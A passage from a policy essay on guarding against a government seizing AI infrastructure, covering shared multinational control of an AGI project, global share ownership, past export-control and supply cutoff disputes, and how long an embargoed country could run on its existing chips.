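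Competing developers have the skill to notice a rival's wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. They would be more likely to find a secret loyalty, which is a model's hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models widely, which leaves the rest of the world better able to look after itself. A single project could adopt rules with similar effects, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought argues that the project's leaders could drop those rules more easily, because the rules would be policy choices, while companies in a competitive market must sell good products to survive.

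One company might still pull far ahead. To limit its advantage, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Forethought concedes that its guess could be wrong, because governments might find it easier to secure one project against theft, and companies racing one another might neglect safety if regulation failed to slow them.

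Competition between companies is a better safeguard against a company than against a government. If all the leading developers are in the United States, a president can send each of them the same order. Forethought argues that a government has limited attention, so it would be less closely involved with each of several projects than with a single one. That may help in normal times, but in an emergency, a president who had already decided to take control would probably be able to deal with four or five companies. Developers in different countries would be harder to seize, but they would be as short of compute as Bengio's network of laboratories.

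### A company with owners around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership among investors instead of giving governments keys. One or more companies would develop AGI under the law of a host country, probably the United States, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares. The host would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly matches this model. He isn't highly confident in the proposal, and presents it partly so that others can compare it with the alternatives.

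The model relies on property law, which is older and better tested than any new AGI treaty. Wealthy and influential people in many countries would own shares and so have a reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom also sees a double veto, since a plan would need support from both the company and the host government. He compares the model with an American national project, which would give no ownership to the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States.

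The host government would still be very powerful. Bostrom notes that Washington can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put its orders first, and that investors may reasonably fear losing control in practice even if they keep their shares. He therefore suggests placing some data centres and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold kill switches. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the American data centres would stop if too few messages arrived. If nine governments sent messages and the centres needed at least four to keep running, any six could shut them down by sending nothing.

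This would bring back the threshold rule, but only for stopping the AI. The company would still be needed to start it, and its owners might include people from countries outside any alliance, which could make coordinated misuse harder. However, Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the classes with more votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept an agreed framework for responsible AI. An outsider could then share in the profits but have almost no say. Shares are also easy to sell, so an owner who disapproves of what the company is doing may leave, as the BND did, and the buyer may have no objection.

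### Countries outside the group

Less than a tenth of the world's people live in the nine countries that would found Intelsat for AGI, and everyone else may see the coalition itself as the threat. A Brazilian or Indian official would have little reason to care whether spying on their country required one key or six. They might even feel safer with two rival AI powers, since each would have a reason to expose the other's abuses and compete for their country's friendship.

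Outside countries would have no keys to enforce the Intelsat project's promise to respect their sovereignty. Crypto AG's customers had a similar problem, because they couldn't tell whether they had bought the secure version or the rigged one. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company and never bought from it. Switzerland could inspect machines made in the country, and the oversight committee found no sign that Crypto had sold Switzerland weak ones. But a second Swiss manufacturer sold insecure equipment to Swiss federal agencies. Most countries would probably find a frontier AI model much harder to inspect than a cipher machine.

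China would be unlikely to rely on such a promise. Forethought expects that centralising Western AI development would lead China to speed up its own and try harder to steal model weights. It also mentions a blockade of Taiwan as a way for China to slow the United States. A project meant to make the coalition's members safer could therefore increase the risk of losing their main source of AI chips.

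Keys would give outside governments some protection of their own, and a shock that swayed the American, British and Australian governments at once might not sway India's or Brazil's. But governments with less in common would agree less often. If each one's chance of consenting to a needed action fell from 80 to 70 per cent, the six-of-nine rule would block that action 27 per cent of the time instead of 9 per cent.

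### Mutual fear and the value of delay

Supporters of shared control reply that democratic partners also fear one another and will demand safeguards to protect themselves. They have good reason to, since the CIA read the messages of NATO allies, and in 2026 an American order cut Europeans off from AI models they used. A German negotiator who remembered both would want records of how every partner used the system, and the right to inspect them. Those records might also protect people the negotiators hadn't considered. But partners would mostly seek protection for themselves. The BND, for example, was uneasy about spying on Italy but helped sell rigged machines to much of the world for 23 years.

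Governments that share a secret also leave more copies of it. According to GPDel, the Germans received a copy of the CIA's internal history of Crypto AG around 2005, which later reached journalists along with German papers. Marty traced the CIA's prisoners partly through flight data from international air traffic authorities, which no single government could have kept from him. A government acting alone would leave fewer traces abroad. The Crypto story, though, came out in 2020, two years after the CIA had sold the company's assets.

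Shared control could therefore be useful even if it only slows governments down, as long as somebody can use the time. Courts took years to deal with rendition, so a delay of a few weeks would have made little difference unless a judge could issue an emergency order. Voters need a delay that lasts until the next election. The project's own staff could act fastest, because they might see an abusive order on the day it arrived.

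Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends several powers that staff could use in that time. The paper is about an American government project and mostly covers dangerous AI, but some of its proposals would also suit an allied project. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. They could also raise objections anonymously, through someone else, and the project would have to resolve them. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block new training runs or wider permissions for the AI. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to the White House. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

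Delay doesn't help if the governments' plans stay secret. Officials in Poland and Romania had years to object to the CIA's secret prisons in their countries, but the public didn't know about them. Staff would need legal protection for telling a court or a parliament what the governments were planning, and some of those governments would resist giving it.

Delay is also dangerous when the governments need to act quickly, as in the cyberattack example. They could reduce that danger by allowing fast approval in an emergency but making it expire. NATO's members approved blanket overflights 23 days after the September 11 attacks. If that approval had expired every six months, they would have had to renew it twice before 2003, when, according to Marty, the prisons in Poland and Romania began operating. They might well have renewed it without asking what was on the planes, but each parliament would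 have had two chances to ask.

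## When countries have cut off critical supplies, who gave way

Governments have cut off one another's critical supplies, or threatened to, often enough to give some idea of who gives way. None of the disputes below involved a government seizing AI infrastructure, so they can't show how the allies or Washington would respond to a seizure. But they test the claim that dependence restrains a government and the rival claim that Washington can override its allies.

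### The MATCH Act

The newest dispute is unresolved. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the US Senate in April, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China.

In the first 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments would list the equipment they want controlled, a step the bill calls "Identifying Chokepoints". They would look for tools that China can't make at comparable quality, or can't make in large enough numbers to meet 75 per cent of its demand. All immersion DUV machines would go on the list, whatever the review found.

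American diplomats would meanwhile ask each ally to stop exporting the listed equipment to China and to stop servicing machines in factories that make advanced chips or belong to companies such as SMIC and Huawei. Servicing includes remote software updates and troubleshooting.

After 150 days, the two departments would have to certify either that the ally had complied or that diplomacy had failed. If diplomacy had failed, Commerce would apply American controls directly to the ally's companies. The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only for an ally already taking concrete steps to comply. If an ally complied and later relaxed its controls, Commerce would have to restore the American controls within 60 days of finding out. The bill would therefore make it even harder for the Dutch to use looser controls on China as a threat.

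These controls could cover nearly any machine an ally exports, because the bill sets the de minimis threshold at zero and counts chips made with American technology. Commerce could also restrict essential components instead of finished machines. But the bill largely exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an and TSMC's plant in Nanjing. South Korea and Taiwan therefore have less reason to join the Dutch in opposing it.

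ASML would lose a lot of money but survive. Quell reports that the company expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China and made a net profit of 5 billion euros in the third quarter. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). JPMorgan estimates the likely loss at 10 per cent of revenue in 2028 (葉, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 2026). The company would almost certainly obey the American rules, even if the Dutch government opposed them.

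The United States would lose much less, because its own toolmakers already face these restrictions and the bill would extend them to their foreign competitors. The main danger is retaliation, which might fall on Europe. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) warns that Beijing could punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding too closely with Washington.

### Dutch opposition and the defence bill

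The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to argue against the bill. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that export controls work best "when countries cooperate out of conviction". Stanciuc reports that in November the foreign ministry rejected the bill's reach beyond American borders as "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament that month that the cabinet was working with Brussels and preparing in case the bill passed.

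Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing POLITICO. Germany has its own companies to protect, because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Two days after the meeting, in Paris, Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US bill "extremely unwise". President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside him, did not name the United States but said that Europe must show solidarity with a member state under economic pressure, according to Chen's *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (2026).

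Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). In public, European leaders seem to have only objected and appealed so far, without threatening to withhold anything.

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since the end of 2023, allows it to answer economic pressure with measures such as tariffs and export restrictions. A qualified majority of member states can approve its use, so one government can't veto it. But the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it amounts to coercion. Together these steps can take about six months, longer than the 150 days the MATCH Act would give the Dutch.

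In July, senators planned to add the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes the plan as a marked escalation of the contest with China. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). This was the last approval that supporters needed before attaching the bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 5 December the MATCH Act was not yet law, but Congress aimed to vote before its holiday recess.

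Dutch lobbying seems to have had little influence on the bill's progress. Reiners writes that the bill looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened the supporters of tougher controls. The Dutch had already been objecting for months, so the change came from American politics. American politics could still help ASML after the bill passes, through lenient enforcement. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over enforcement, and President Trump wants good relations with China. According to 葉, the White House has told the EU that the bill is Congress's initiative. ASML would then depend on how the president chose to enforce the law, and the next president might be stricter.

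### The Siberian pipeline

European governments won a similar dispute in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies were supplying turbines and compressors based on American designs. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American licences. The extension worked much like today's foreign direct product rule.

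Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts. The British government used a 1980 law to forbid companies to obey the American order. The French government ordered Dresser France, a Texan company's subsidiary, to deliver its compressors. When companies shipped equipment, Washington cut them off from American goods and technology, but the shipments continued. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, after about five months. He announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, though the French government denied being part of any such agreement.

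Dependence for defence doesn't always force an ally to give way. These four countries held out even though they relied on the United States to protect them from the state they were trading with. The United States also needed them, because it planned to station new nuclear missiles in Western Europe the following year, and a long quarrel with the host governments could have endangered that plan.

American suppliers were also replaceable. General Electric had already shipped some of the turbine rotors when the sanctions began, and a French company had a licence to make more. When the American company Caterpillar lost an order for pipelaying machines, Komatsu of Japan took it.

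ASML would find it harder to defy Washington, because its machines need American parts that nobody else supplies. More recently, European governments have also failed to protect companies that defy Washington. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply. Many, including the French oil company Total, left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to American banks and customers.

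The 1982 dispute is also better evidence that allies can refuse an American order than that they could impose an embargo. The Europeans were defending profitable sales. An embargo to punish a seizure of AI infrastructure would require them to give up sales, and their companies would object.

### Japanese chemicals and Korean chips

Japan tried to use a chokepoint against South Korea in 2019. That July, it began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three materials: photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in displays. Japan made about 90 per cent of the world's photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and about 70 per cent of its hydrogen fluoride. The Japanese government said it was worried about lax Korean export controls. The Korean government saw the measure as revenge for court rulings that Japanese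 companies must compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War.

The threat seemed strong in theory. In 2018, South Korea bought less than $400 million worth of the three materials from Japan and exported more than $120 billion worth of chips.

But Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running. They had stocks, Japan approved the first licences in August, and some Japanese suppliers moved production to their Korean subsidiaries. The South Korean government complained to the World Trade Organization and paid for research into domestic substitutes. By 2022, South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride had fallen by more than four fifths. Photoresist was harder to replace, and most of it still came from Japan.

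The dispute lasted until March 2023. South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted better relations with Japan and offered to compensate the workers from a Korean fund. Japan then lifted the controls. It had got much of what it wanted, but only after nearly four years and a change of government in Seoul. By issuing licences, Japan had avoided a crisis in the chip industry but had also given its customers time to find other suppliers.

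### China's rare earths

China got results much faster in 2025. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced sweeping new tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and in May Ford shut a factory in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. Reiners points out that the controls also hit European companies, although the dispute was with the United States.

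The United States responded in May by using its own chokepoints, restricting sales of chip design software and some jet engine technology to China. The two governments reached a truce in June, under which China promised to issue licences faster. The United States lifted the software restrictions in early July.

In late September, the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. On 9 October, China announced a second round of controls, adding more rare earths and claiming authority over some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and both sides agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year. The United States also cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to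 10 per cent.

A supplier had therefore made Washington suspend an export control that it had justified on national security grounds. This is good evidence that some chokepoints can make the United States change policy. China also made concessions but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

No American ally could easily repeat what China did. China's magnet exports were worth about $3 billion a year, less than a thousandth of its total exports, so it could stop them at little direct cost. ASML's machines and TSMC's chips matter far more to the Dutch and Taiwanese economies. China also had no American security guarantee to lose, and it could respond to American tariffs with its own.

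### The Dutch order at Nexperia

In the autumn of 2025, China also used a chokepoint against the Dutch government. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker that belonged to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the American Entity List. On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister took the power to block Nexperia's major decisions, using a 1952 law on emergency supplies for the first time. The government said it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended him and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee's control.

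China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70 per cent of its European output to China for packaging. The finished chips are simple and cheap, and nearly every car contains some. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker needs months to test and approve a replacement. By the end of October, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada.

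China began to allow some exports again in early November, after Trump's meeting with Xi. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. China didn't get everything it wanted, because the court's measures stayed in force and the European and Chinese parts of the company kept fighting over wafers.

Of these disputes, the Nexperia case is the closest to a seizure of AI infrastructure. The Netherlands took partial control of a foreign-owned chip company, and China, which controlled a later step of production, pushed the Dutch government to back down. People who think mutual dependence restrains governments can reasonably cite the case. But the Netherlands is much weaker than the United States, and Nexperia needed China to package new chips every week, while a data centre full of working chips doesn't need anything so urgently.

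| Dispute | Supply and threat | Cost to the side applying pressure | Cost to the other side | How long | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act, 2026 | American technology and parts, with controls on allied toolmakers that keep supplying China | Small so far; Chinese retaliation possible | Perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of ASML's revenue | Since April 2026 | Nobody yet; Congress is close to a vote |
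| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | American turbine technology, with penalties for European companies that supplied the pipeline | Lost orders and a quarrel with four allies | Penalties on several European companies | About five months | The United States |
| Japan and South Korea, 2019 to 2023 | Three chipmaking and display materials, under individual licences | Lost sales, especially of hydrogen fluoride | Uncertainty and the cost of substitutes, but no halt in chip production | Nearly four years | South Korea first, under a new president, then Japan |
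| Rare earths, 2025 | Rare earths and magnets, under licences and then wider controls | Little lost revenue, but tariffs and technology restrictions | Shortages and stopped car production | April to October | Both |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Packaged chips, under a Chinese export ban | Idle capacity in China | Lost car production, mostly outside the Netherlands | Five weeks for the full ban, seven for the Dutch order | Both, though the Dutch suspended their order |

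### Why some threats worked

Five disputes are too few for firm conclusions, particularly since China fought two of them at the same time and settled both after the same meeting. But some explanations fit better than others.

How quickly a cutoff does damage seems to matter most. China's two cutoffs stopped car production within weeks, and governments made concessions soon afterwards. Japan's controls never stopped a chip factory, and the dispute lasted for years. By this standard, South Korea and Taiwan have stronger threats than the Netherlands, whose refusal to ship machines would take much longer to do damage.

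How quickly buyers can switch to a substitute matters more than how many substitutes exist. Nexperia had nothing like ASML's monopoly, yet carmakers couldn't replace its chips within a month. In the first few weeks of a cutoff, an ordinary supplier can have as much power as a monopolist over any customer with low stocks. Clayton and colleagues argued that a supplier's power fades quickly once buyers have a modest alternative, and that may be true over several years.

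A government also needs to be able to withstand the harm it would suffer from cutting off supplies, though Japan's case shows that a threat can fail even when that harm would be small. China met all three conditions for leverage listed in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, but those conditions don't cover speed or how much the supplier is demanding.

In these disputes, governments mostly gave up things they could live without. The United States suspended a rule, and the Dutch minister suspended one order while a court kept control of the disputed shares. South Korea resisted for years when the issue was its courts' authority and compensation for forced labour. A leader who had seized AI infrastructure would have to give up much more and might then go to prison, so the same shortage that swayed Trump in 2025 might have no effect.

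Unity helped the Europeans in 1982 because Washington had to punish companies in several allied countries at once. The EU ministers who backed the Dutch in November 2026 might gain a similar advantage, but they would need to agree to act together as well as complain. Japan would be an especially useful partner. According to 葉, the MATCH Act would also put pressure on Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon, so a joint refusal would leave Washington with fewer places to find replacements.

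It is less clear how relying on the United States for defence affects what a country will do. The Europeans relied on it and still refused an American order in 1982. But no country under American protection cut off supplies to the United States itself in any of these disputes. Such countries may have been too afraid to try, or they may never have had a strong enough reason, which a seizure of AI infrastructure might give them.

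### A middle-power coalition against superintelligence

One proposal is for middle powers to sign a binding treaty and use trade restrictions to stop any country, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its supporters think middle powers can't win an AI race themselves, and that without a treaty they would have to ally with a superpower and hope it still respected their sovereignty after it won.

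Treaty members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. They would also agree beforehand on limits to AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

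All members would impose each penalty at the same time. This would make the threat more predictable and spread any retaliation across the whole group. It would also correct a weakness in the Dutch position, since Washington or Beijing can now single out the Netherlands for pressure.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Neither threshold measures control over chips. By a rough count, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Spain, Canada and Australia would pass both, so the treaty could start without the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. Its export controls would then have little effect on chip production. The EU and Japan together have enough economic output but less than a tenth of the world's people, so they could not start the treaty on their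 own. A third threshold, requiring members to control at least two or three of the main chokepoints, would make the early penalties more credible.

The stronger penalties would cost members far more than any of the five disputes cost the countries involved. The EU and the United States trade more than 1.6 trillion euros in goods and services a year, so a complete break would severely damage both economies. Each member would be tempted to keep trading while the others stopped, which is one reason Leicht objects to plans of this kind. Members would also be asking a superpower to give up technology that it might expect to determine the balance of power permanently.

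The plan's supporters think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if countries join early. They recognise that a superpower may accept even complete isolation for a while once it believes that superintelligence is close and will bring total victory. They also expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose more trade. That could happen, but the first members would have to bear the costs before the coalition was large enough to bring those benefits.

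Fixed triggers and joint penalties might work better for a narrower purpose. For example, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could agree to stop exporting chips, memory and chipmaking equipment to any government that seized shared data centres and locked its partners out. They would ask that government to restore access, which is a much smaller demand than ending its most advanced AI research. Each government would have to write its export rules beforehand so that the agreement could work quickly.

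## How long a government could run on the chips it already holds

Suppose those four governments signed such an agreement and all stopped exports the day after a seizure. The installed stock, meaning the chips and chipmaking machines already delivered, would still be working. How well the embargo restrained the leader would depend on how soon the lack of new deliveries began to hurt, and on how much the leader could do before then.

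### The chips already in the United States

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip. Chip companies had sold about 20 million of these units by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The American share would then have been around 14 million units. Abecassis and colleagues put it at only about 1.1 million for October 2025, probably because they counted known large clusters and not every chip sold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which also looked only at large clusters, put the American share at about 75 per cent, close to the estimate from customs records.

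These chips would be easy for a government to find. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* locates 44 per cent of it at 86 sites.

The number of running chips would keep growing for a while after the last shipment, because chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, only about 16 million of the 20 million units were running at the end of 2025. If it takes six months, about 12 million were. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. Some of the idle chips may still have been abroad, since Nvidia can record a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer. Still, a seized industry would probably have at least a few weeks' worth of new chips waiting to go online.

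### The arithmetic of an embargo

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means that it doubles every nine months. Epoch AI put the rate at roughly six times a year in 2023. If sales keep growing steadily, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. A government that receives no new chips then has, after *t* years,

share of trend = 1 / 2.5ᵗ

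If the stock of compute would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a government limited to the chips it already holds would have 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had after one year, and 16 per cent after two. The stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the government would have 33 per cent after one year.

If factories at home can supply a fraction *h* of the chips that would have arrived, the formula becomes

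share of trend = (1 + h × (2.5ᵗ − 1)) / 2.5ᵗ

If home factories provided a quarter of the former supply, then after one year the government would have 55 per cent of what it would have had on its earlier trend. This assumes that the factories expand as fast as the world industry did before the embargo, which would be very hard for a country that couldn't import machines. The table also includes a case in which home production stays at a quarter of the rate at which chips were arriving when the embargo began.

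| New supply during the embargo | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| None, and 9% of working chips fail each year | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| Home production at a fixed rate, a quarter of arrivals when the embargo began | 70% | 49% | 23% |
| A quarter of the chips that would have arrived | 72% | 55% | 37% |

These percentages measure lost growth. The government still has every chip it started with, except any that have broken down. Falling behind a trend would matter to a leader who wants to stay ahead of other countries, but it might not matter to one who wants to control people at home.

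That leader would have some time before other countries caught up. Countries other than the United States and China hold about 18 per cent of AI compute, a quarter of the American share. If their stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year while America's stood still, they would catch up in about 18 months. If they also received every chip that would have gone to the United States, they could catch up in about six months. But they would need data centres and electricity for those chips, many of which are American designs that Washington could forbid anyone to supply. China would need more than two years at the same growth rate, which its own industry is unlikely to sustain. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

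Measuring only raw computing power may understate the loss. Epoch also measures how much work chips can do for AI agents, which depends on their memory and communication speed as well as their processing speed. This capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power. If that growth continued, a government stuck with its old chips would after one year have 22 per cent of the capacity it would otherwise have had.

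### How long the chips last

Estimates of a chip's working life vary widely. SpaceDaily reports that a Meta study found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent. It also reports that critics of the AI boom expect chips to last two or three years, while Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) includes an estimate of five to ten years of physical life but three to five years of economic life. David Bader, a data scientist quoted there, estimates that a chip can be used for training for 18 to 24 months and then for running models for another five years.

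Much of the disagreement over chip lifespans is about profit. As Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains, a working chip loses its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output sells for. An embargo would make old chips more valuable, because nobody could buy new ones. A government that had seized the data centres might not care about profit anyway.

The chips' physical lifespan matters more here, and it seems to be long. Goedecke collects some anecdotal evidence of this. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Even if 9 per cent of chips failed every year and nobody could repair them, 62 per cent would still work after five years.

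Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also notes that the last two years of shipments make up most of the stock, so retiring old chips barely affects the total. If computing power grew steadily by 2.5 times a year, 84 per cent of it would be less than two years old when an embargo began. For at least the first two years, wear would therefore set the government back much less than missed deliveries would.

### Delays along the supply chain

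How soon an embargo hurts depends on which supplies stop. A Taiwanese embargo could hurt soonest, because Taiwan ships finished processors and packaged modules. American data centres would install the chips they had and then receive almost nothing from TSMC's Taiwanese factories, so the effect would appear within weeks or a few months.

A Korean refusal to sell high-bandwidth memory would take slightly longer to have an effect. Packaging plants could keep assembling modules until their memory ran out, and those modules would then need shipping and installation. The best evidence of how severe the damage would eventually be comes from China, where Epoch expects Huawei's output of AI compute to fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. That comparison partly reflects Nvidia's growth, and Huawei has other problems, but a memory shortage alone can evidently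 hold back a large chip designer.

A cutoff of Japanese photoresist would affect an earlier stage of production. Chip factories can store some photoresist, but it typically deteriorates within a year or so. An advanced wafer then spends around three months or more in production. A Japanese embargo on American factories might therefore take most of a year to affect data centres.

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep full-time staff at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Unnamed people quoted in the Taipei Times (2024) said EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Anyone planning an embargo would need to know whether "quickly" means days or months.

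Estimates for other equipment come from the debate over China. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the Dutch and Japanese tools in China's advanced factories would all be inoperable within a year of losing service. In his congressional testimony, *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) judged that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, though he was arguing for a servicing ban and had reason to stress its effect. He also reported that SMIC's most advanced factory had kept operating with help from Dutch and Japanese companies after losing all American equipment and support.

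ChinaTalk gives two reasons why a complete servicing ban might also work slowly. ASML's field engineers in China are mostly locals who would stay and could find new employers. Unauthorised suppliers could copy some parts, though lithography parts would be the hardest to replace.

An American government would be in a better position than a Chinese one. It could order ASML's American staff to keep working, and ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. But the staff would still need German mirrors and lasers, and Dutch parts and software. American factories might therefore keep running longer than the estimates for Chinese ones, though probably not years longer.

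Withholding new lithography machines would take the longest to have an effect. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and takes three Boeing 747s to transport, according to McGuire, and engineers must then install and test it before a factory can use it. ASML's chief executive has said that China needs 10 to 15 years to match the company's most advanced machines. The United States would start with more of the technology than China, but an embargo could still keep it from building advanced factories for years.

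The table gives rough estimates of these delays.

| What the allies withhold | What keeps working | When American data centres would run short |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips from Taiwan | Everything already delivered | Weeks to a few months |
| Korean memory | Packaging, until stocks run out | A few months |
| Japanese photoresist | American chip factories, until stocks run out or spoil | Most of a year |
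| Servicing and spare parts | Machines that haven't yet broken down | Perhaps several months to more than a year |
| New lithography machines | All existing factories | Several years |

The last three rows concern factories in the United States, which still make only part of the chips that American data centres buy. If Taiwan kept shipping chips, Dutch and Japanese refusals would have little effect for a long time. A leader who planned a seizure could also lengthen most of these delays by stockpiling chips, memory and spare parts, as Chinese companies did before the 2023 controls. Suppliers might notice unusually large orders, but in a boom they could easily mistake them for ordinary demand.

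Taiwan could cause trouble sooner by withholding ordinary chips as well. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that Taiwan also makes many older kinds of chips for cars, factories and consumer goods, and that industries using chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of value a year worldwide. American carmakers might have to stop work, as some did during the Nexperia dispute, while the data centres were still running normally. That would put pressure on a leader who needed public support. But it would hurt millions of people who had nothing to do with the seizure, and Taiwan would lose even more of its exports.

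### Factories on American soil

New factories in the United States would make a Taiwanese embargo less effective. TSMC began volume production in Arizona in late 2024 and made its first American wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processor in October 2025. At that time, the processors still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and the packaging plants planned for Arizona weren't due to open until around 2028. A government that seized the Arizona factory then couldn't have finished most of the processors made there.

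Memory is a similar problem. Micron has made its most advanced memory mainly in Taiwan and Japan, which limits the usefulness of Washington's power to give it orders. Micron expects the first wafers from its new Idaho factory in 2027. SK Hynix plans to package high-bandwidth memory in Indiana from 2028, using memory chips from South Korea.

The scarcest input would limit home production. If the United States could make a quarter of its processors but only a twentieth of its memory, it could complete only a twentieth of the modules. The 55 per cent in the example requires making a quarter of every input, including packaging.

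Trade policy is pushing production towards the United States. Under terms announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. The United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. A Taiwanese company building an American chip factory could import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of special chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its capacity afterwards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States, which Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible.

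If the United States made half of its own AI chips and kept expanding production during an embargo, it would still have 70 per cent of its trend level after one year and 58 per cent after two. Taiwan would have lost much of its power to cause a sudden shortage. But the new factories would need Dutch servicing and Japanese photoresist, so the Netherlands and Japan would gain influence over American production that they don't have while most of the chips come from Taiwan, though this influence would take effect more slowly. Moving factories to America would therefore give a leader more time, but American production would still depend partly on other countries.

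### The June 2026 order

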